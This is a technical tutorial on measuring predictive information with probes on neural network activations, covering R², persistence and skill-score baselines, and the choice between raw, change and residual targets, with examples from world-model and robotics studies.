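# Measuring predictive information in learned representations: probe targets and significance testing

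## What a probe for future states measures

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network carries internally. A network turns input into output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer takes as input. The network learns to produce these numbers during training, and nobody assigns them meanings, so a researcher who wants to know whether they encode, say, the position of a ball on a screen has to test for it. The usual test is to train a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to compute the ball's position from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the ball's position.

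Researchers also train probes to recover future states, such as where the ball will be some steps later. The future usually looks a lot like the present, so a probe can score well even if the network represents only where the ball is now, since that roughly indicates where it will be a moment later. Researchers often take a high score as a sign that the network predicts, or even that it has a working model of its world, but whether the score supports this depends on how they set up the measurement.

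### The parts of the experiment

The experimenter freezes the weights of a trained network and runs it on recorded data, such as a robot's camera frames, the moves of a game, or the words of a text. At each time step $t$, the experimenter saves the activations of one layer as a vector $h_t$, called the representation, and pairs it with the target, which is the quantity the probe should predict. The experimenter then trains the probe on some of these pairs and scores it on the rest, which are held out from training.

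In *Probing Graph Representations*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023) probed networks that process molecules for chemical properties. They follow the usual interpretation, in which a good held-out score is evidence that the representation contains the property, and a poor score means the information is either missing or in a form this probe cannot use.

The choice of probe matters. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Its advocates argue that the network's later layers can easily extract whatever such a simple map can. Advocates of shallow networks, with a hidden layer or two, reply that a network may store a quantity in a nonlinear form. However, a more flexible probe may score well by memorising accidental patterns. Akhondzadeh and colleagues chose linear probes for their basic test because the results are easier to interpret.

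### R², the usual score

For a target that is a number, such as a position or an angle, the standard score is R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value in held-out sample $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probe's output and $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the held-out values. The numerator is the probe's squared error, and the denominator is the squared error from always predicting $\bar{y}$. A perfect probe scores 1, one that only matches this baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

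R² measures a probe's error relative to how much the target varies, so R² values for different targets are not directly comparable. If a cart's position has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a probe with a root-mean-square error of 5 centimetres has an R² of 1 − 25/100 = 0.75. If the standard deviation is only 5 centimetres, the same error gives an R² of 0.

R² can fall far below zero on new data. On its training data, a least-squares probe with a constant term cannot have a negative R², because it could always predict the mean, which scores zero. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report an R² of about −278 for a probe that predicts a molecule's moment of inertia from one type of network, while probes on several other networks score roughly 0.4 to 0.8 on the same property.

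If the target is a vector, the experimenter needs a rule for combining the R² scores of its coordinates. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, average the scores, weighting each by its coordinate's variance. This equals one minus the total squared error divided by the total variance, so a few coordinates that vary a lot can dominate the result.

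### Probing for the present

The best-known probing results concern the present state. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of the board game Othello that listed the moves but didn't show the board. The model learned only to continue the list with a legal move, and the version trained on 20 million random games failed at this 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained probes to classify each tile as empty, black or white at that point in the game. Because there are three categories, the score is an error rate instead of R², and always answering "empty" gives an error rate of about 47%. Linear probes never got below 20%, not far from the 27 to 29% they reached on an untrained copy of the network. Probes with a hidden layer got down to 1.7%, compared with roughly 26% on the untrained copy.

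The network appeared to represent the board nonlinearly. Then Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the linear probe but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent, instead of by colour. At one of the late layers, the probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. The network was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the change in labels. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later extended the work to seven language models and conclude that these also induce the board layout.

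The Othello result is interesting because the input contains no board, whereas in other settings the input shows the present state directly. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two learned game simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND, for object positions, using the console's memory as the ground truth. Both simulators learn from recorded play to generate the next frames of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, a linear probe on either simulator recovers the paddle's position with an R² above 0.99. But a linear probe on the raw pixels reaches 0.9989, so this score is no evidence that the simulator learned anything.

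A probe for the ball's horizontal position scores 0.85 on IRIS, 0.81 on DIAMOND's best layer and −1.31 on raw pixels. The pixels show the ball when it is in play, so the negative score means only that a linear probe fitted to that many frames could not extract its position. Similarly, one of DIAMOND's later layers scores −0.27 with a linear probe but 0.91 with a nonlinear one.

In IRIS, a probe on the component that compresses each frame already scores 0.83 for the ball. The transformer, which then forecasts how the game unfolds, adds 0.02. Zhang suggests that the two components have different roles and concedes that probes on single frames cannot fully evaluate the forecasting.

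### Moving the target into the future

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider constructed a case in which a probe for the present state does not measure prediction at all. They used CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. They made the representation identical to the true state and added noise to the step that forecasts the next state. The probe has an R² of 1 at every noise level because its input is the true state. As the noise increases, the forecasts get worse and the controller that relies on them earns less reward.

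They found a similar but less clear result in three trained world models, which are networks that learn to forecast the consequences of an agent's actions. In most conditions, their probes' errors in reading positions were 0 to 7% of those of a shuffled-target control. Yet on CartPole, the forecasts of the models trained on images diverged from the real trajectory within 30 steps. Velocity is part of the explanation, because a single image does not show it and the probes recovered it less well than position.

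To probe for future states, the experimenter pairs the same representation $h_t$ with $s_{t+K}$, the state $K$ steps later. $K$ is called the horizon. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali et al., 2025) probed a robot-control model at horizons of 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps. It included the longer horizons because a robot arm's movement takes time to show its effect, whereas a move in a board game changes the board at once.

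### Predictive information

What such a probe ought to be after is whatever the representation tells about the future state beyond what the present state already tells. Information theory has an expression for this, the conditional mutual information, and it serves here as the definition of predictive information:

$$I(h_t; s_{t+K} \mid s_t) = H(s_{t+K} \mid s_t) - H(s_{t+K} \mid s_t, h_t)$$

The entropy $H(a \mid b)$ is the average uncertainty about $a$ that remains after seeing $b$. Predictive information here is the uncertainty about the future that remains after seeing the present, minus the uncertainty that remains after also seeing the representation. It is never negative, and it is zero when the representation adds nothing. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby's *Predictability, complexity and learning* uses the same term for the mutual information between a process's past and its future.

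The result depends heavily on what the experimenter includes in $s_t$. If $s_t$ is only a pendulum's angle, a representation built from several frames can have predictive information because it can also encode the pendulum's velocity. If $s_t$ includes the velocity too, and the simulator is deterministic, meaning the next state is a fixed function of the current state and the action, then the only uncertainty about the future is which actions the agent will take. Any predictive information the representation still has must be about those actions. This is unsurprising in a network that chooses actions, and it is a more modest finding than an internal model of physics.

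Zero predictive information does not mean that a network forecasts badly, either. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026)

 supplies an example, and this grid-walker study can supply it exactly because the process is so simple. The researchers trained small networks on random walks across a grid that must end at a set point after 20 steps. The walker's position together with the step count contains everything the past can tell about the rest of the walk. With that pair as $s_t$, a representation of the past has no predictive information left to offer, although the trained transformers predict the next move as well as the process allows. Drop the step count from $s_t$ and the predictive information becomes positive, because the representation encodes the step count too.

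The definition also has a direct link to R². If the target is a single number and all the variables are jointly Gaussian, then

$$I(h_t; s_{t+K} \mid s_t) = \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \frac{1 - R^2_{s}}{1 - R^2_{s,h}} \ \text{bits}$$

where $R^2_{s}$ is the score of the best forecast from the present state alone and $R^2_{s,h}$ the score from the present state and the representation together. If the present gives 0.90 and the addition of the representation lifts this to 0.92, the predictive information is about 0.16 bits. The score of a probe on $h_t$ alone, which is the number that experimenters most readily report, does not appear in the formula. Real data are rarely Gaussian, and a real probe reaches only the usable information, the part that its class of models can extract, so in practice the formula is a guide and not an estimator.

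### Three claims, one score

Suppose a probe on $h_t$ reaches an R² of 0.9 for the state ten steps ahead. At minimum, this means that the future state is decodable from the representation. The held-out score, together with a significance test against chance, is the right kind of evidence for that claim. But the claim is weak, since it would also hold for a photograph of a slow-moving scene.

A stronger claim is that the representation predicts the future state better than the present state alone does, meaning that predictive information is positive. Testing this requires measuring, on the same held-out data, how well the present state alone forecasts the target and how much the representation improves on that. The minimum baseline is the persistence forecast, which assumes that nothing will change.

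The claim that the network uses this information to produce its output is stronger still. No held-out score can establish it, because a probe only finds a correlation, as Nanda and colleagues point out. Establishing it requires an intervention, in which the experimenter alters the representation and checks whether the output changes to match, as Li and colleagues did for the current board in Othello.

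Models with nearly identical probe scores can differ widely in task performance. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), four working variants of one world model all had a present-state R² of 0.89 or 0.90 on PushT, a simulated pushing task, but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. This comparison covers only one task with three evaluation seeds, and it does not isolate what the planner used.

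### The choices an experimenter makes

An experimenter who wants to support more than the weakest claim has to make five choices in order, because each one constrains the later ones.

1. **Target.** The probe can predict the future state itself, its change from the present, or what remains after the best forecast from the present. The horizon belongs to this choice as well.
2. **Baseline.** The score needs a rival, such as the persistence forecast or a probe on the network's input. Which rival is a serious one depends on the target.
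3. **Split.** Neighbouring time steps are nearly copies of each other, so the experimenter has to decide what counts as held-out data. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider assign complete episodes, continuous runs of the agent, to either training or testing.
4. **Uncertainty estimate.** Error bars need a unit of repetition: the time step, a block of steps, the episode or the separately trained network. Treating every time step as an independent sample usually makes the bars too narrow.
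5. **Significance test.** The experimenter has to say what chance would look like. Molinari and colleagues shuffled the targets 100 times and compared the real score with the shuffled ones, a procedure that assumes the samples are interchangeable to begin with.

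## How similarity between present and future inflates the fit

For a simple enough state, a few lines of algebra give the R² that a forecast from the present state alone would reach.

### What the present state scores by itself

Suppose the state $s_t$ is a single number, such as the temperature of a room. We assume it is stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and correlations over time stay the same throughout the recording, and we choose units in which the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. The autocorrelation $\rho$ at horizon $K$ is the correlation between the state and its value $K$ steps later, which in these units is the average of $s_t s_{t+K}$.

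The persistence forecast gives $s_t$ as its answer for $s_{t+K}$. Its mean squared error is

$$E[(s_{t+K} - s_t)^2] = 1 + 1 - 2\rho = 2(1 - \rho)$$

and since the target's variance is 1,

$$R^2_{\text{persistence}} = 1 - 2(1 - \rho) = 2\rho - 1.$$

A forecaster can improve on this by shrinking the present value towards the mean. The forecast $a s_t$ has a mean squared error of $1 - 2a\rho + a^2$, which is smallest at $a = \rho$. The error is then $1 - \rho^2$, so the best linear forecast from the present has an R² of $\rho^2$. Climate forecasters call this damped persistence. Barnston (2010) describes seasonal forecasts in which last month's departure from normal sea temperatures outside the tropics shrinks to about 37% of its size over three months.

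| Autocorrelation ρ | Persistence forecast, 2ρ − 1 | Best linear forecast, ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

The two scores differ by exactly $(1 - \rho)^2$, which is why they agree to two decimals at 0.98.

Suppose that a layer holds a copy of $s_t$ and nothing else. A linear probe predicting $s_{t+K}$ from this layer learns the weight $\rho$ and gets an R² of $\rho^2$. At $\rho = 0.98$ the R² is 0.96, yet the predictive information is zero. A better network might not change this, as with the random walks on a grid. If each new value is 0.98 times the last one plus fresh random noise, no representation of the past can predict the future better than $s_t$ does.

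In that process the autocorrelation at horizon $K$ is $0.98^K$. The copy's score therefore falls from 0.96 at one step to 0.67 at ten steps and 0.30 at thirty. A reader could easily mistake a graph of this gradual decline for evidence that the network predicts many steps ahead, with less accuracy at longer horizons.

Most representations encode the present state imperfectly. Suppose a linear probe recovers the present state with an R² of $q$, and its errors are unrelated to the future once the present is known. The same representation then yields an R² of $q\rho^2$ for the future state, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the present and future states. With $q = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.98$, this is 0.86. A future score close to $q\rho^2$ is therefore no evidence that the representation contains information about the future beyond what the present state provides.

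After half a period, a pendulum is at the opposite point of its swing, so $\rho = -1$. The persistence forecast then scores −3, while the best linear forecast, which flips the sign, scores 1. In general, $\rho^2$ is the score of the best linear forecast, and a nonlinear forecast from the same present state may score higher.

### Recognising the episode

A probe can also score well without any reading of the present state, if the data come from episodes that differ a lot from each other. Suppose the recordings cover many rooms, each with its own thermostat setting. The law of total variance splits the variance of the temperature into two parts, where $e$ is the episode:

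$$\text{Var}(s) = \underbrace{\text{Var}(E[s \mid e])}_{\text{between episodes}} + \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(s \mid e)]}_{\text{within episodes}}$$

Suppose 90% of the variance in temperature lies between episodes. A probe that always outputs the average temperature of the episode's room leaves only the remaining 10% as error, so its R² is 0.9 at any horizon within the episode. The representation only has to identify the room, not contain the current temperature. If the network processes camera images, the wallpaper may be enough to identify it.

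The same split explains why the pooled autocorrelation stays high. If the temperature's autocorrelation within each room is $r$, the pooled autocorrelation is $0.9 + 0.1r$. Even if the temperature within each room fluctuates at random, so that $r = 0$, the pooled value is 0.9 at every horizon. A plot of pooled autocorrelation against horizon therefore levels off at 0.9 instead of zero.

With $r = 0$, the best linear forecast from the present temperature scores 0.81, less than the 0.90 from the room's average, because a single reading gives only a rough estimate of the average. A representation that encodes the room's average therefore has predictive information by definition, about 0.46 bits if the variables are Gaussian. But this information is about something that stays constant throughout the episode, so an experimenter who wants evidence that a network represents how things change should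 count the room's average as part of the present state.

Variance between episodes also shrinks the differences in R² between layers. If 90% of the variance is between rooms, a probe that gets every room's average right and explains a share $f$ of the variation within rooms has an R² of $0.9 + 0.1f$. Probes on two layers that score 0.91 and 0.93 look almost the same, although the first explains 10% of the variation within rooms and the second explains 30%. Recognizing an episode is even easier when parts of it appear in both the training and the test data, which is a problem with the data split.

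Meteorologists ran into this because they often pool forecasts from many places and dates. Hamill and Juras, in *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics*, warn that if an event is more frequent in some of the pooled samples than in others, the scores can show skill that the forecasts lack. They identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data misrepresents the groups that make it up. In an example from their journal article, Hamill and Juras (2006), the forecasts are random draws from the long-run weather statistics of two places. The measured skill of these forecasts is positive, and it increases as the two places become more different.

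### Static coordinates in a pooled score

Most states have many coordinates. The pooled R², which weights each coordinate by its variance, is

$$R^2_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_j v_j R^2_j}{\sum_j v_j}$$

where $v_j$ is the variance of coordinate $j$ and $R^2_j$ its own score. Suppose a robot's state consists of the height of the table, which differs between episodes but never changes during one, and nine joint angles that move all the time. The table height has a variance of 91 and each angle a variance of 1. A probe that gets the table height exactly right and explains none of the movement scores 91/100 = 0.91. The plain average of the ten scores is 0.10.

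The units alone can produce such a gap. A height in millimetres has a million times the variance of the same height in metres. Rescaling every coordinate to unit variance removes this effect, but it doesn't help if most of the coordinates are static. With 90 static coordinates out of 100, the score is back at 0.9. Rescaling also gives coordinates that are mostly noise as much weight as the others. Reporting the coordinates separately, or at least the moving ones apart from the static ones, avoids both problems.

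### The skill score

Forecasters have a standard way to take an easy baseline into account. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines a skill score as the gain in accuracy over a reference forecast, as a share of the gain that a perfect forecast would bring. With squared error and persistence as the reference, this is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{probe}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{persistence}}} = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{persistence}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{persistence}}}$$

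where MSE is the mean squared error and both forecasts face the same held-out data. A perfect probe has a skill of 1, a probe that only matches persistence has a skill of 0, and there is no lower limit. At $\rho = 0.98$, where persistence already has an R² of 0.96, a probe with an R² of 0.97 has a skill of 0.25, and one with an R² of 0.95 has a skill of −0.25. On the R² scale the two probes look equally good.

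Positive skill still does not prove that a representation contains predictive information, because persistence is a weak baseline when the state changes quickly. The best linear forecast from the present has a skill over persistence of $(1 - \rho)/2$, which is a negligible 0.01 at $\rho = 0.98$ but 0.25 at $\rho = 0.5$. At $\rho = 0$, the best linear forecast is the long-run mean, so a probe that always outputs that mean would have a skill of 0.5 and appear to remove half of the error.

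One option is to use a stronger reference. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, considered the long-run mean (which meteorologists call climatology), persistence, and a weighted mixture of the two. The mixture that puts weight $\rho$ on the present value and $1 - \rho$ on the mean is the damped persistence forecast from above. Against this reference, a linear probe on a representation that encodes only the present state can't have positive skill, apart from sampling error. Another option is to change the probe's target to how far the state moves.

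### How large the problem is in practice

How much of a score comes from similarity depends on the data and the quantity being predicted, so the experimenter has to measure it. Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023) did so in *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* with a baseline that always answers with the episode's initial state. They trained transformers on BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the grey key". One model saw the grid at every step. A "blindfolded" model received only the initial grid, the instruction and the actions so far, although in half of its training examples it also saw the last grid before the task was complete. At each action, a two-layer probe had to reconstruct the grid that the action would lead to.

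The results below are for the simpler of two environments, a single room. The location row shows the percentage of correct answers. The other rows show mean average precision, a score out of 100 that weights rare object types as heavily as the empty cells that fill most of the board.

| What the probe reconstructs | Always the initial state | Probe on the model that sees every grid | Probe on the blindfolded model |
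|---|---|---|---|
| Object types, whole board | 82.2 | 56.6 | 64.4 |
| Object colours, whole board | 80.1 | 48.5 | 67.4 |
| Agent's location | 7.4 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Object types near the agent | 39.8 | 84.4 | 75.2 |
| Object colours near the agent | 23.2 | 83.4 | 75.1 |

For the whole board, the initial state beats both probes by a wide margin. In the harder environment, which has four rooms, it scores 78.5 for types and 85.1 for colours, compared with 66.9 and 44.4 for the better of the two models. Yun and colleagues expected the initial state to do well on the board, because only the agent and the objects it handles ever change. They base their conclusion mainly on a comparison with untrained networks, whose probes score between 20 and 27 on the board. The trained models score much higher than that, but because they score below the initial state, they seem to hold only a lossy copy of it,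 even though they received it as input.

The agent's location is much better evidence. It changes constantly, so the initial state alone is almost useless for predicting it, and the blindfolded model can only compute it by tracking the effect of each action. A single score for the whole grid would have hidden this, because the agent occupies only one cell.

In some brain recordings, by contrast, neighbouring time bins have hardly any similarity that could inflate the score. *SpikeProphecy* (Minnick, Geng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for forecasting how often each of many simultaneously recorded neurons in a mouse's brain will fire. A model sees the spike counts from the last ten 50-millisecond bins and predicts the counts in the next bin. On 39 recording sessions with 27,212 neurons, the persistence forecast, which repeats the last count, has a correlation of −0.003 with the true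 counts, while Mamba, the best of seven deep networks, reaches 0.500.

Yet persistence has a lower mean absolute error than every deep network, at 0.260 against Mamba's 0.283. Only a simple regression on each neuron's own history does better, at 0.253, and its correlation with the true counts is also near zero. Minnick and colleagues note that most bins contain no spikes, so persistence usually predicts zero and is usually right. Absolute error favours forecasts near the median, which is zero for a neuron that is silent most of the time, whereas the networks output an expected count, which is always above zero. Squared error would give a different ranking, because with $\rho$ near 0 the persistence forecast has an R² of about −1. Since a baseline can do very badly on one measure and well on another, the experimenter has to compute it on the same measure as the probe.

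The headline correlation of 0.500 is an average that gives more weight to neurons with larger variance. The unweighted average for the same network is between 0.08 and 0.175, depending on the brain region. The persistence result is also a little surprising, because for the summed activity of all neurons, persistence reaches a correlation of only 0.03, compared with 0.14 for a linear model and 0.756 for Mamba. For these results to hold, almost everything predictable would have to lie in nonlinear combinations of the recent past, so an independent check is worthwhile.

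### Persistence in transformer activations

The autocorrelation that inflates a score is the target's. When the target is an embedding, such as a language model's own activations some words later, the inflation depends on how slowly the embedding changes. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured this in five language models with between 160 million and 9 billion parameters. They centred and rescaled the activations, then took the average dot product between positions a given number of tokens (words or parts of words) apart. In the shallowest layers, this autocorrelation disappears within a few tokens. It grows with depth, and in the deepest layers it reaches a plateau that extends across the whole text.

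The plateau is the variance between episodes, where each episode is now a text rather than a room. When Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the tokens' positions within each text, which destroys all order in time, the plateau remained. When they subtracted each text's average activation, it disappeared. Because they scale the total variance to one, the plateau's height is roughly the share of variance that lies between texts. What remains after the subtraction still fades gradually with distance, and its total grows over the first half of the network, then roughly levels off. So if a deeper layer's future activations are easier to predict from its present ones, the reason may be only that the layer encodes more about what kind of text it is.

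They also clipped each layer's values at the 5th and 95th percentiles, because a few very large coordinates would otherwise have dominated the dot products. Such coordinates can likewise dominate a pooled R² on raw activations.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the activations at the preceding 500 positions can account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. This figure doesn't measure forecasting, because they projected each activation onto the space spanned by the earlier ones. The weights therefore depend on the activation they are meant to explain, and 500 arbitrary vectors would also capture some of its variance. They also found that the autocorrelation at a given distance changes with the position in the text, so the activations are not stationary. This matters more for the formulas $2\rho - 1$ and $\rho^2$, because a single $\rho$ for a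 layer averages over positions that behave differently. The experimenter therefore has to run the persistence forecast on the held-out texts themselves, position by position if there are enough texts.

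## Choosing the target: raw state, change or residual

The raw state, the change and the residual are each the future state minus some forecast of it. R² compares a probe's error with the error of a constant prediction, so the subtracted forecast becomes the baseline that the probe has to beat.

| Target | Formula | What a probe beats if its R² is above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | $s_{t+K}$ | The long-run mean |
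| Change | $s_{t+K} - s_t$ | The persistence forecast, corrected for average drift |
| Residual | $s_{t+K} - g(s_t)$ | $g$, the best available forecast from the present state |

### The raw target

The raw target is suitable when the experimenter only wants to know whether the future state can be decoded from the representation. For example, someone building a collision alarm for a robot does not need to know whether the alarm works by predicting the future or by reading the present well. Decoding the raw target is weak evidence of prediction, because a copy of the present state already scores $\rho^2$.

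The same weakness appears when researchers use the raw future to train a network. *JEPA-x* (2026) compared two versions of a network that learns from video. One also had to output the next physical state, and the other only the change in state. Decoding the present position of the object being moved gave a score of 0.986 for the first version and 0.978 for the second, which matched a network with no extra task. A network trained to output the current state scored 0.991. Training on the raw future therefore seems to have taught the network a little more about the present, and *JEPA-x* describes that target as "present-state-heavy". Neither version controlled its environment measurably better than the network with no extra task.

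High similarity to the future state can mislead in the same way. *AdaPolicy* (2026) describes a robot policy with a component meant to predict the state at the next chunk of actions from the present state. Without training on the next chunk, the component's output had a cosine similarity of 0.9977 with the present state, so it was nearly a copy. With that training, its similarity to the present state fell to 0.9650, but its similarity to the true future state was 0.9424, so it was still closer to the present than to the future.

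### What subtraction removes

Suppose the state is $s_t = m + u_t$, where $m$ stays constant throughout an episode and $u_t$ varies. Then

$$s_{t+K} - s_t = u_{t+K} - u_t$$

and $m$ is gone. In the earlier example of rooms with different thermostats, the room averages cancel. In the robot example, the height of the table has no variance left, so it no longer contributes to the pooled score.

Using the change as the target also removes most of the benefit of persistence. A persistence forecast predicts zero change, so its R² is 0 if the state has no average drift. In that case, a probe's R² for the change equals its skill score against persistence. *What Do Latent Predictive Vehicle Representations Retain?* (2026) reports a closely related measure at each horizon, the error of a network's own forecasts divided by the error of persistence.

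A robot's surroundings barely differ from one step to the next, so Molinari and colleagues considered a positive R² on the raw future trivial and chose the change target for their robot policy instead.

The probe must still use only $h_t$ as input. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a decoder to recover a robot's action from the difference between two successive representations. This is a sensible way to make a network sensitive to actions, but the later representation already contains information about the outcome. A probe on this difference therefore measures how well the network registers a change, not whether it predicts one.

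### Regression to the mean

Subtraction doesn't remove everything that the present state tells about the future. An unusually warm room will probably cool, and an unusually cold one will probably warm up, so the present temperature predicts the change. For a stationary state with mean 0 and variance 1,

$$\text{Cov}(s_{t+K} - s_t,\ s_t) = \rho - 1, \qquad \text{Var}(s_{t+K} - s_t) = 2(1 - \rho).$$

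The R² of the best linear forecast of the change from the present is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

$$R^2 = \frac{(1-\rho)^2}{2(1-\rho)} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}.$$

At $\rho = 0.98$ this R² is 0.01, which hardly matters. But if the state is independent noise, $\rho$ is 0 and the R² is 0.5, although nothing can predict the next value. This is because half of the variance of the change comes from the present value, which the probe may already have. For example, after a die lands on six, the next roll cannot be higher, so someone who has seen the six knows something about the change but nothing about the next roll.

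Medical statisticians have known this for decades. *Analyses of ‘change scores’ do not estimate causal effects in observational data* (Tennant, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) credits Oldham with first pointing it out in 1962. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) describes it as mathematical coupling, a correlation that arises because one variable is part of the other. For two independent measurements with equal variance, the correlation between the first measurement and the change is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, or about −0.71. Squaring this gives the 0.5 above.

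The effect can be much larger when the spread of the state changes over time. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, give a general formula for the correlation. If $k$ is the standard deviation of the future state divided by that of the present state, squaring their formula gives

$$R^2 = \frac{(1 - k\rho)^2}{1 + k^2 - 2k\rho}.$$

As $k$ approaches 0, the R² approaches 1. This could easily happen with a robot arm that starts each episode in a random position and finishes near the same bin. If the horizon reaches the end of the episode, the change is roughly the bin's position minus the arm's present position, so a probe can predict the change almost perfectly from the present position and the average endpoint.

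Research on stroke shows how far such a score can mislead. Many studies had reported that a patient's initial impairment explains 80 to 90% or more of the variance in recovery, defined as the later score minus the initial one. In *Recovery after stroke*, Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the one study they found that listed individual patients. Once seven patients who did not fit the supposed rule were excluded, the initial score correlated at −0.95 with recovery but only 0.75 with the later score, which gives an R² of 0.90 for the change and 0.56 for the outcome. The two fits had identical errors for every patient, so the change looked more predictable only because its variance was larger.

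Hope and colleagues also simulated patients who all gain 33 points on a scale that stops at 66. They then shuffled the later scores among the patients, which destroyed any relation between initial and later scores. The initial score still correlated at −0.88 with the change, because the ceiling had narrowed the spread of the later scores.

Researchers who defend the recovery rule accept the arithmetic but dispute how much of the evidence it undermines. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* accepts that for unrelated scores, the right null value for the correlation is −0.71, not 0. It also discusses Oldham's remedy, which is to correlate the change with the average of the two measurements. With equal variances, that correlation is zero whatever the value of $\rho$. The remedy doesn't work for a probe of future states, because the average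 includes the future value. The adjusted null value still applies, so the experimenter should compare a probe's R² for the change with the R² obtained from the present state, not with zero.

### Why a high autocorrelation may not help

A pooled autocorrelation of 0.98 limits the R² from regression to the mean to 0.01 only if the forecast uses just the present value. In the rooms example, 90% of the variance is between rooms and the rest is random fluctuation within each room. The pooled $\rho$ is 0.9, so one temperature reading predicts the change with an R² of 0.05. A representation that also identifies the room encodes how far the present temperature is from that room's average, so it predicts the change with an R² of 0.5, as with the die. Subtracting the present temperature removes the room's average from the target, but the probe can still use the room's identity to predict the change.

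The relevant autocorrelation is therefore the one within episodes, and the forecast from the present should use both the current value and the episode's average. An image embedding may encode these two in different coordinates, in which case even a linear probe can combine them.

Measurements on robot data confirm that the present state can predict a good deal of the change. In *The Right Future for Action*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used three frozen image and video networks to encode images from LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. A linear probe on the present embedding alone predicted the change in that embedding with an R² of 0.404 for VGGT, 0.152 for V-JEPA2 and 0.126 for DINOv2. Some of this is presumably regression to the mean, and some comes from information in the scene about the robot's task. A score of 0.3 for a robot policy would therefore be well above this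 baseline with V-JEPA2 or DINOv2, but below it with VGGT. VGGT, whose changes were the easiest to predict, was also the worst of the three for reading out the robot's actions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable*, probed Fast-WAM, a robot policy that learns to generate future video during training but acts without generating any. They used the change target to isolate movement from the static scene. For the main component of the change, a probe on the first of the network's 30 layers had an R² of 0.69, compared with 0.89 on the last. The first-layer score suggests that much of the change is predictable from something close to the input. Wang and colleagues account for this by subtracting the scores of an otherwise identical network trained without the video objective, so their main result doesn't depend on the 0.89 score by itself.

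### The residual target

The residual target is the future state minus the best forecast of it from the present state, rather than minus the present state itself. Tennant and colleagues use the related term "exogenous change" for the non-random part of a later measurement that the earlier one does not determine. For a probe, the procedure has four steps.

1. Decide what counts as the present state. It should include velocities and episode averages if the experimenter does not want credit for them.
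2. Fit a forecast $g(s_t)$ of the future state on the training episodes.
3. Freeze $g$ and subtract its output from the future state, in both the training and the held-out episodes.
4. Train the probe to predict the remainder from $h_t$, and score it on the held-out episodes.

A flexible forecast $g$ overfits its training data, so its residuals there are too small. The experimenter can avoid this by fitting $g$ on some of the training episodes, computing residuals on the others, and rotating. Starting from the raw future or from the change gives the same residuals. Clifton and Clifton show that once a linear regression includes the baseline value, switching the outcome from the raw future to the change lowers the baseline's coefficient by exactly one and leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

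If $g$ is the best possible forecast from the present, a positive R² means that the representation contains predictive information. Results on the other two targets can only suggest this. The conclusion may not hold if a better forecast than $g$ exists. For example, a linear forecast of a pendulum's position misses any nonlinear dependence on the present. A probe could pick up that dependence from a representation that only copies the present, making the representation look predictive.

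*MORA* (2026) trained linear probes to predict, from the input history, how far an existing forecasting model would be off on average over the next 96 steps. For DLinear, a simple linear model, the probe's predictions had a median correlation of 0.471 with the true errors on weather data, but only 0.008 on ETTm1, a data set of electricity transformer measurements. DLinear had therefore left much more linearly predictable information in its errors on the weather data. An experimenter can run a similar check before probing a network by training a flexible model to predict the residual from $s_t$. If the model succeeds on held-out data, $g$ is too weak.

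The inputs to $g$ matter as much as its form. In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues built a residual target by regressing the change in the image embedding on the robot's joint state and its actual upcoming actions. This removes everything that the actions linearly explain, but the regression leaves out the present image embedding, so regression to the mean in that embedding can remain in the target. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) proposes a comparison that guards against this. One model predicts the residual from the current state and any side information, another also receives older history, and only the second model's improvement over the first counts.

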